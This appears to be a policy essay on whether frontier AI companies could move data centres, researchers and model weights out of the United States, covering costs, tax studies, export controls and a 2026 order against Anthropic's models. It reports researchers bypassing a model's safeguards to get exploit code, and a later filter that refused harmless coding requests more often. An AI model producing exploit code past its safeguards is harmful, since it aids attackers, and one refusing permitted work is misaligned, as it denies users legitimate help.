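Most of the cost of a delay comes from receiving the same money later. At a 6% discount rate, $10 billion of value that arrives a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. That is close to the model's figure, which suggests that the model leaves out a major concern for frontier developers. A rival that gets its chips a year sooner can train better AI models, win customers with them and use them to develop the next generation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this advantage, but an estimate based on hourly rents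 can't include it. A year's delay would probably cost OpenAI or Anthropic more than the model estimates.

In the paper, "time to power" is the wait between a project's approval and its first working chips. The estimates are 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Connecting to the electricity grid causes most of the delay. The UAE's officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while German developers have to wait to connect to one of Europe's most congested grids.

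American developers often avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines beside the data centre. Sites that do this take 18 months on average, compared with 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. But turbines are running short too. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

In the model, the UAE ranks first and the United States second, with a data centre in the UAE worth 3.5% more than an American one. A one-year delay to American projects would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If American projects were completed nine months sooner, the United States would rank first.

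No current safety law would cause such a delay, because these laws regulate models and their developers, not the construction of data centres. Local opposition is a more likely cause. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Companies already avoid slow states, and according to the paper, the American average depends largely on places like Texas rather than California. The five states with the most sites on Epoch AI's list are Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. Companies based in San Francisco therefore already do much of their computing in other states, and SB 53 still applies to them.

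The model's figures are rough. The American timeline is given with moderate to high confidence, but the others with only moderate to low confidence, and the estimate for projects on India's grid is based mainly on two data centres. The timelines exclude finding land and getting planning permission. In the model, a data centre also earns the same everywhere, although cloud prices for some chips were 23% higher in South Korea. A 100 MW data centre is about a tenth the size of New Carlisle, so finding power for a frontier site could take longer than these estimates suggest, especially in a small country.

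### Moving a cluster or building the next one elsewhere

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt cluster costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. A company moving such a cluster from Ohio to Finland could ship the servers, but it would have to leave the buildings, land and utility connections behind, sell them if it could, and pay for new ones in Finland.

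The company would also lose half of the four-year working life that the Carnegie model assumes for its chips if it switched them off for the two years it took to build the new site. A sensible company would finish the new site before moving the chips, but they would be two years older by then, and it would probably prefer to put new chips in the new building and leave the old ones running in Ohio.

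The next cluster involves none of this waste, because the company hasn't bought the chips yet and has to pay for a building wherever it goes. The extra cost of choosing Finland is only the difference between the Finnish and American sites in speed, power, taxes and so on. The Carnegie ranking suggests this difference is small. If losing 5.5% of its value puts an American data centre behind those in Finland, Canada and India, then each of those must be worth at least 94.5% as much as an American one that opens on time.

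AI companies are growing so fast that where they build next matters more than where their existing clusters are. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so it added about two-thirds of its capacity in 2025. If a company kept tripling its compute every year, left its existing chips in place and put everything new abroad, two-thirds of its compute would be abroad after one year and eight-ninths after two.

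In practice a move couldn't start that quickly, because most of the data centres due in the next two years are already under construction. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all in the United States and should reach full size in 2027 or 2028, with a combined capacity of about 9.1 gigawatts. A strict safety law passed today could therefore affect where companies put their compute much more in 2029 than in 2027. Governments would also notice a move early, because satellites can photograph the site of a large data centre from the day builders clear the land.

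Recent proposals suggest that more of the next data centres will be built abroad. Arnold's *AI data center build advances at full speed* (2026) reports that more than 23 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds were under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) covers proposals for sites of more than 100 MW. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Six months of proposals are weak evidence of a trend, because many proposed data centres never open. Power shortages and local opposition are also more likely reasons for the change than safety laws.

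### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

In 2019, Singapore paused the growth of data centres but left existing ones alone. Its Economic Development Board (EDB) explained that data centres used a lot of land, water and energy and added to the country's carbon emissions. The pause ended in 2022, but Singapore remained cautious. In July 2023 it announced only about 80 MW of new capacity, shared among four operators, in what EDB (2023) called a pilot. That was small compared with the 1,400 MW the country had in 2024.

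Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centre capacity in 2020, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an organisation that monitors the region's economies. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, which Yaacob cites, counted 94 MW in operation in 2023 and 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, almost twelve times as much. Johor now has almost as much capacity as Singapore, at 1,110 MW against 1,118 MW, according to another consultancy's figures in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

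These counts vary a lot. Singapore's own total is higher than the consultancy's. Fortune (2025) put Johor's capacity in 2024 at more than 1,500 MW, while AMRO's table gives 397 MW for the same year. Fortune's figure is also higher than later counts of working capacity, and may include data centres that weren't yet open.

DayOne Nusajaya shows how fast a company could build there. Builders began clearing the land for the site's AI part in June 2023. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that this part had 50 MW running by the end of 2024, 240 MW by January 2026 and 473 MW by October, at a total cost of $17.9 billion. The first 50 MW took about 18 months, and reaching full size took another 21.

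AMRO says Singapore's pause helped cause this boom, but it lists many other attractions. Johor has plenty of water and little risk of earthquakes, and Malaysia's average electricity price is the lowest among the region's five main economies. Johor can also use Singapore's undersea cables and engineers. Malaysia lets new data centre companies deduct 60% or 100% of their capital spending from taxable income, on top of the usual allowances, or pay a reduced tax rate instead. American and Chinese companies could both treat Malaysia as neutral ground, and Chinese demand for chips outside China brought in more business.

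Most of Johor's growth came after 2023, when the pause was over and the AI boom had begun, which is another reason to doubt that the pause alone caused it. Singapore's continuing shortage of space and power probably mattered more than the formal pause. There is no sign that the pause drove out Singapore's existing data centres, though much of the new construction went to Johor.

The pause was also more like a cap on compute than a disclosure law, and the operators it stopped had an excellent alternative nearby.

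Johor has since become more selective too. Between June and October 2024 it rejected about 30% of data centre applications, mostly because the operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. By the end of that year, data centres had applied for more than 11,000 MW of power, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Cushman & Wakefield reports stricter limits on power and water use in 2026. A place that attracts business because its rules are loose may tighten them once the business arrives, and companies that plan to use a data centre for ten or twenty years have to allow for that.

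### Can one model train in several places?

Training can happen far from both the researchers and the customers, as it did for the Chinese companies in Malaysia, because nobody is waiting for an answer during a training run. Distance matters more when the finished model serves customers. A signal in optical fibre takes about 65 milliseconds to travel the 13,000 kilometres from Texas to Abu Dhabi. Someone chatting with a model wouldn't notice that delay, but it might matter for a self-driving car that needed an instruction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect services that need fast responses to grow, and point out that some privacy laws require companies to process data inside the country.

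The chips in a training run, however, need to exchange data constantly. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. At the end of every step, each group calculates a small correction to every weight, and all the groups average their corrections before continuing. Chips within a group exchange partial results many times during each step, so they usually have to be in the same building.

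If two groups of chips are in different countries, averaging the corrections can take longer than calculating them. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections takes up two terabytes. A connection that carries 400 gigabits per second moves 50 gigabytes per second, so sending the set takes 40 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 80% of the time.

A faster connection helps distant data centres work on the same training job. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, over its own fibre network for this purpose. Google has also said that it trained Gemini Ultra (2023) across several data centres, and OpenAI has said the same of GPT-4.5 (2025).

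The sites can also average their work less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train alone for up to several hundred steps before they merge the results. If the two sites in the example merged after every 100 steps, they would calculate for 1,000 seconds and then wait 40, so the chips would be idle less than 4% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between merges, which can make the final model worse. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model across three continents, but that model had only 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the number in the example.

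Some kinds of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Distant sites can produce the attempts and send back mostly text and scores, which take up far less space than a trillion corrections. The sites also need regular copies of the updated weights. Experiments can also run at separate sites, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

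By 2026, large companies could split a training run between distant sites in one country. They publish little about their newest runs, so it is less clear whether they could train a frontier model across continents without losing much speed or quality.

Developers have a strong reason to try splitting work across sites, because single sites are becoming very hard to power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if past trends continued, about as much as nine nuclear power plants produce. If splitting works well, a developer that wanted to leave the United States could use several smaller sites in Finland, Canada and Malaysia instead of finding 9 gigawatts in one country. The Carnegie estimates for 100 MW data centres would then be a better guide to how soon it could start.

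### American plans in the Gulf

The largest site that American developers have planned abroad is the campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. According to plans that Epoch AI recorded that year, it would cover ten square miles and eventually draw 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for OpenAI's part, Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's rough guess was that Stargate UAE would reach full size in 2029 and the whole campus in 2030.

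The UAE offers speed, money and a good position for serving customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. A developer could build there for these ordinary commercial reasons without trying to escape a safety law. But once a campus like this exists, a developer that did want to move its training abroad would have a place to do it.

War has made the region look less safe. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting also disrupted the ports that receive building materials. The Carnegie ranking that puts the UAE first doesn't account for the war, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled its effects separately. If the war delayed projects by six months, raised construction costs by 10% and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost, a data centre in the UAE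 would be worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a one-year delay, a 20% rise in construction costs and a 1% premium, it would be worth 7.8% less, and the UAE would fall to sixth place.

Even the worse scenario may underestimate insurance costs. The paper also cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to 5% of the insured value after the fighting began. A 100 MW data centre costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so insuring all of it would cost $190 million at that rate, compared with $38 million at 1%. Operators might insure only part of the value, and premiums may fall if the region stays calm, but a developer choosing a site for the next decade can't count on that.

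The Gulf also has less electricity than people often assume. Its countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would use 44 terawatt-hours if it ran at full power all year, more than 5% of the Gulf's total.

Other countries have large plans too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced gigawatt-scale sites in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than twelve times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Announced projects can be slow to start, though. The EU had promised up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, and in June 2025 it received 76 expressions of interest. By that December, OpenAI was running about 100,000 chips at its site in Abilene, Texas. A year after the EU received the expressions of interest, nobody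 had started building a gigafactory.

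## Would the researchers go?

A company can ship its servers to Finland, but each of its researchers has to agree to go. Nobody publishes a list of the people who build frontier models, so the available counts cover a much larger group.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people outside China whose AI research, datasets or models are publicly visible. The United States had 220,520 of them in 2025, about 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed. India had 50,460, Germany 48,520 and the United Kingdom 34,370. Switzerland and Singapore had the most per capita, with about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

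The best recent figures on China come from The Economist, which in March 2026 analysed 600 papers from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. By this measure, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. The magazine warns that counting conference papers may miss people in America's frontier laboratories, which keep much of their work secret.

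Those laboratories are more concentrated than either count suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google in nearby Mountain View.

### Laboratories abroad

London is the main exception. Google DeepMind started there and employs about 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States, but its research team there had only about 30 people, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). OpenAI had around 200 people in the city that spring, including sales, policy and other staff, and has taken an office for 544 that should open in 2027 (RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). Anthropic had more than 200 people there, including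 about 60 safety researchers, and took space for around 800 (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026).

The companies are also growing inside the EU. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced an office in Milan, adding to its offices in Dublin, Paris, Zurich, Munich and London. The Zurich office is small and mainly does research. OpenAI plans to hire 450 people in Ireland, some for a new applied AI laboratory, according to *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026).

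Safety rules don't explain this pattern. Dublin, Paris, Munich and Milan are all under the EU AI Act, which is broader than California's law. OpenAI said it chose London for its talent, and *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a property developer who gave the same reason. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than two and a half times the total for all of 2025.

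So a developer can do research abroad without asking anyone in San Francisco to move, by hiring people who already live in London or Zurich. If it keeps hiring faster there than at home, the share of its researchers who work abroad will grow over several years. Moving the existing team would require those researchers to agree to relocate.

### How strongly do inventors respond to taxes?

There seem to be no studies of whether safety laws change where AI researchers live. Economists have studied taxes instead, because tax rates change often and patent records show where inventors live.

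*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) tracks the moves of "star scientists" between American states from 1977 to 2010, defining a star as someone in the top 5% for patents over the previous ten years. Inventors give their home address on a patent application and gain nothing by misreporting it, so the recorded moves are physical relocations, unlike profit shifting, which companies can do on paper.

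Moretti and Wilson estimate a long-run elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax. This means that if the share of income scientists keep in Texas rises by 1% relative to California, the net flow of star scientists from California to Texas eventually rises by 1.8%.

That is a strong response, but far fewer scientists move than stay. New York's 2006 tax cut, which lowered the rate on the top 1% of earners from 7.5% to 6.85%, illustrates the difference.

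- Leaving federal tax aside, a top earner now kept 93.15 cents of each dollar instead of 92.5, or 0.7% more.
- Moretti and Wilson estimate that each 1% gain adds 0.4% a year to a state's stock of stars, so this cut added about 0.28%.
- New York had roughly 1,150 stars, and 0.28% of 1,150 is about 3 people a year.

After ten years the state would have 30 more stars, an increase of 2.6%.

Companies with laboratories in several states also shifted star scientists between them, but only slightly. If a state cut its corporate tax from 10% to 1%, so that companies kept 10% more of their profits, the share of the average company's stars who worked in that state rose by about 0.7 percentage points. Corporate taxes had no effect in states that taxed companies only according to their sales there, because moving a scientist away didn't lower the company's tax. A safety law that applies wherever a developer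 sells its models would give it equally little reason to move its researchers.

The study is fairly convincing that tax changes caused scientists to move. Scientists moved after taxes changed, not before, and the results held when Moretti and Wilson allowed for other changes in each state's economy and policies. But they also found that tax differences explain little about where star scientists live. California had high taxes throughout and kept attracting scientists.

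Moving to another country is harder than moving to another state. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) studied how the number of top 1% inventors in a country changes with the share of income they keep after tax. It found an elasticity of only 0.03 for those living in their home country, but about 1 for foreigners. If a country with 1,000 domestic and 100 foreign top inventors changed its taxes so that they all kept 10% more of their income, it would gain about 3 domestic inventors and 10 foreign ones.

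American laboratories employ many foreigners, and people who have already left one country may be readier to leave another. About 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, the same share as took it in the United States. But Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors responded less to a country's taxes when their employer did more of its research there, as is the case for most of the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Few inventors of any kind emigrate. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, which draws on the same research, shows that 4.6% of superstar inventors moved between countries, compared with 0.6% of typical inventors.

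### What a company would lose by moving alone

Specialists live near each other partly because it makes changing jobs easy. An engineer in San Francisco who is tired of OpenAI can join Anthropic without selling a house or taking a child out of school, and a company that needs an expert in chip networking can probably find one nearby. People also pick up ideas from former colleagues and friends at other companies. Investors like to be close to the companies they fund, so a researcher with an idea for a startup has a reason to stay too.

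In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 American inventors and found that the number and quality of their patents rose considerably when they moved to a city with many others in their field. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69% of the country's inventors in that field.

Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reports an earlier version's estimate that a 10% larger cluster raises a top inventor's yearly patents by 0.66%. If that held for much bigger differences in size, an inventor who moved to a cluster a tenth as large would produce about 14% fewer patents (0.1^0.066 ≈ 0.86).

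This is only a rough guide to AI, because a large developer would bring part of its cluster with it and patents are a poor measure of progress on a secret model. Still, a loss of 14% or less wouldn't stop a company that had a strong reason to go.

The people who refused to move could be a bigger loss, because rivals nearby would be hiring and these staff would know a good deal about how their employer's models work. Staff would have fewer local offers if every developer moved to the same city together, but competitors would find that hard to arrange. Moving is easier for small companies such as Manus, which transferred its engineers to Singapore.

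Google's recent experience shows what a partial move involves. In 2023 it merged its Californian laboratory, Google Brain, with London's DeepMind, but the researchers stayed on separate continents. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that this complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places (*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, The Straits Times, 2026). In 2026 Google concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI research, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, both moved there from London. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day management and is staying in London. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, left to start a company that raised $1.1 billion in seed capital.

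The move didn't cause all of this. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports competing explanations for Hassabis's decision, and Google was losing researchers in California as well. But Google moved only some of its leaders, and only to its own headquarters, yet not everyone went. It also chose California seven months after SB 53 took effect there. The law covered Google wherever its leaders worked, but having them in one place evidently mattered more to the company than distance from California's government.

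### Visas can hold people or push them out

A developer that moved from San Francisco to Toronto would need Canadian visas for most of its staff and their families. Foreign employees on temporary American visas might also lose the chance to settle in the United States, which some have waited years for.

American immigration policy may be pushing the other way. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 and court orders still block its collection, but the administration has appealed and has proposed a further fee of $103,265, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it told investors that changes in immigration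 policy might make it harder to recruit and keep staff. It also warned that officials could retaliate for its political advocacy with immigration measures against its employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). Companies list many possible risks in such filings, and this one describes no actual case.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Slightly more still arrive than leave, but the net gain dropped from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a twelve-month rolling average.

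Most Chinese-born researchers already in the United States stay there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed up a sample who worked in the country in 2019 and found that 87% were still there in 2025, a loss of little more than 2% a year while hostility between the United States and China grew. Researchers in China also tend to stay. The Hoover Institution traced 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never studied or held a position outside China.

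Immigration policy therefore seems to affect where researchers first settle much more than whether they later leave. If the United States stays hard to enter, its AI developers will have a growing reason to hire in London and Zurich, whatever happens to safety law.

### Could AI do the work of those who stay behind?

A company whose models write code and run experiments might need fewer people, and so have fewer to persuade to move. Anthropic is planning on something like this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share filing, describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI.

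There is little evidence that AI companies already depend less on researchers. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year, according to a company filing, but higher sales could explain this even if research took as many people as before. In the same filing, Anthropic calls talent "one of our most important advantages", and it has taken enough space in London to quadruple its staff there. Companies would be unlikely to compete this hard for researchers if they expected to need few of them soon.

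If AI takes over most of the research, relocation could become easier or harder. Moving 100 people is simpler than moving 2,000, and the models can run wherever there are chips. But each of the 100 would be harder to replace and would have better offers from rivals, so a few refusals might stop the move.

### Would a safety rule feel like a tax?

The tax studies may be a poor guide to safety rules, because an income tax takes money from the researcher and a safety rule mostly costs the employer. An engineer at OpenAI earns the same salary whether or not the company has to report incidents to California. Moretti and Wilson found that academic scientists didn't respond even to personal tax rates, and they suggest that colleagues and prestige mattered more.

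Some researchers also want stricter rules. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a bill that several of those companies opposed. Two years later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety and accused it of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (Koopman, 2026). Neither case shows how common such views are among staff, but a company that announced it was leaving California to avoid safety rules could expect some employees to object publicly and some to quit.

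Unlike a tax, a limit on training would prevent researchers who stayed from working on the largest models, and many of them took the job to do that work. Some would follow the work abroad, even for a lower salary. Those who left would probably be the least worried about the risks, so a laboratory that reopened where the limit didn't apply would have lost many of the people who used to argue for caution.

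## Can a government stop an AI company from leaving?

A developer with a data centre ready in Finland and researchers willing to go there could still need its government to let it leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop an American company from leaving and probably would.

The essay considers a company that wants to end the US government's power over it, perhaps because of strict safety rules or political pressure. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, not just open an office abroad. If it moved to Vienna but kept renting computers from Microsoft, for example, the US government could still restrict it by giving orders to Microsoft.

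Redwood doubts a company could leave secretly. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. At least hundreds of employees would also have to coordinate. Banks, shippers and cloud companies would risk prosecution if they helped. The company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood expects it would then fall behind its rivals unless it already had a large lead.

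If this is right, AI companies can't credibly threaten to leave the United States to prevent regulation. The argument depends on what powers the law gives a president and whether a president would use them.

### Chips and the export regulations

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department regulates what may leave the country through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, so Redwood is right that a company would be exporting its servers if it shipped them to its own building abroad, even though it sold nothing.

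The regulations also apply to many chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan using American technology, so the US government can restrict where they are sent. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip rule of November 2026 kept this power over shipments worldwide. A company that left its old chips in Ohio and ordered new ones for Finland could still need American permission.

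At present, a developer generally wouldn't need a US licence to export AI chips to Finland or Canada. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a general licence requirement, but the November rule formally repealed it. Exports to China and some other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, still need licences, and the November rule added five more countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five, but a developer that moved its head office abroad would lose that exemption.

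The existing controls have a large gap, but the government could close it quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

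### Money and emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. If a developer tried to transfer its money to a new Austrian parent company, the president could block the transfer. Redwood thinks losing access to American banks would be crippling, because almost every large foreign bank also does business in the United States and would have to avoid the developer too.

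The president would first have to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The act requires the threat to come wholly or substantially from abroad, which is harder to show when the company causing concern is in San Francisco. The government would probably argue that the threat was a foreign state gaining control of the technology. Redwood expects courts to accept that argument because they have read the requirement broadly.

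A court ruling against President Trump's tariffs, which he had based on the same act, raises some doubt about how far the act's powers go. Redwood considers tariffs different because they are taxes, whereas a freeze is a restriction. That seems reasonable, since the act expressly allows the president to block transactions.

But the act has exceptions. The Berman Amendment stops the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this amendment when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Model weights might also count as informational materials, although no court appears to have decided this. Another exception protects transactions that ordinarily go with travel.

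Staff are therefore the hardest part of a company for the government to keep in the country. Redwood accepts that employees could probably leave with their own money. But the government can restrict some of the work they do abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for Americans who supported advanced chip production in China, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The Commerce Department would need to write and justify a new rule before it could place similar restrictions on engineers at an AI laboratory in Vienna.

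The government could use either the export regulations or the emergency powers act without a new vote in Congress, and violating either can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Redwood therefore thinks it would be much easier for a president to keep a company in the country than to nationalise it.

### Can model weights leave freely?

Model weights are the easiest asset to move. A two-terabyte file would take less than half an hour to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

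The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Commerce Department gave these weights their own entry, 4E091, on its control list. The rule's repeal in November 2026 removed the entry.

No standing American rule applies specifically to model weights. The general export regulations can still apply to them, including the bans on supplying embargoed countries and certain military users. But a developer that copied its weights to a subsidiary in London would not ordinarily need a licence. Redwood's statement that moving the intellectual property "would be illegal" is therefore too strong unless the government has already acted.

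The US government has several ways to act. The Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter, create a new list entry, or use a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The president could also try to use the emergency powers act. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, which the export regulations cover.

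Free speech law might limit these controls. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so a company could in principle escape a control on its weights by publishing them before the government acted. Its competitors would then have them too.

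The timing of an order matters more than the missing list entry. If a company copied its weights abroad before the order arrived, the government couldn't recall the file. But the company would still need chips to serve customers with that model and to train the next one. A frontier model also loses much of its commercial value within a year or so, so the weights alone would give the company only a short head start.

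### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models three days after their release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to send either model abroad or to let any foreign national use it.

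Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries obtaining the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same.

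Lawyers doubted the order was valid. Harvard Law Review points out that customers who send questions to Fable never receive its weights or source code, and that Commerce had previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency procedures for controlling an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

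These doubts did little to help Anthropic, because it had to comply at once. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The 2018 act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. An order might similarly stop a company from leaving for months, even if a court later struck it down.

The government would also have a stronger legal case for stopping a move than for cutting off customers. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, and copying their weights to a data centre in Vienna is much more clearly an export than answering a question from someone who lives there.

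### Austria's invitation

Austria asked the European Union to consider hosting Anthropic while the order was still in force. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed in a letter to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that they "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), a Reuters report from June 28. But he didn't say how Anthropic could move, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

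The order that prompted the invitation would also have made it hard for Anthropic to accept, because the company would have needed an American licence to bring its two best models to Europe.

By then the government had begun to ease the controls. On June 26 it let selected American organisations use Mythos again, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, two days after Reuters reported Austria's letter.

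Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

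The timing and the company's position explain fairly well why Anthropic did not move. The order lasted 18 days, while a new data centre takes about two years. Most of Anthropic's known large computing sites were in the United States, and the company was a few months from filing to sell shares there. Anthropic negotiated successfully with Washington, which was faster and cheaper than rebuilding the company in Europe.

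The episode is good evidence that the government can restrict an American developer within hours and that the developer will obey. It is weaker evidence about relocation, because Anthropic didn't try to leave. The episode may have given companies a reason to put more computing capacity and staff abroad before the next dispute.

### Manus left China, but Beijing undid its sale

China has gone further by intervening after a company had already left. The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks for its user. In 2025 the startup moved its headquarters to Singapore, taking about 40 of its roughly 120 staff in China and laying off most of the others. The move was fairly simple because Manus ran largely on models from other companies, including Anthropic, so the startup didn't need huge data centres of its own.

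In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April, China's main economic planning body ordered the companies to undo the sale.

Meta and Manus complied after China blocked their deal. eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026), an AFP report from August, says Manus told users it would delete some data going back to late December as part of the separation. Many of Manus's earlier investors were discussing buying back in, and the Chinese technology company Tencent was likely to become the largest shareholder.

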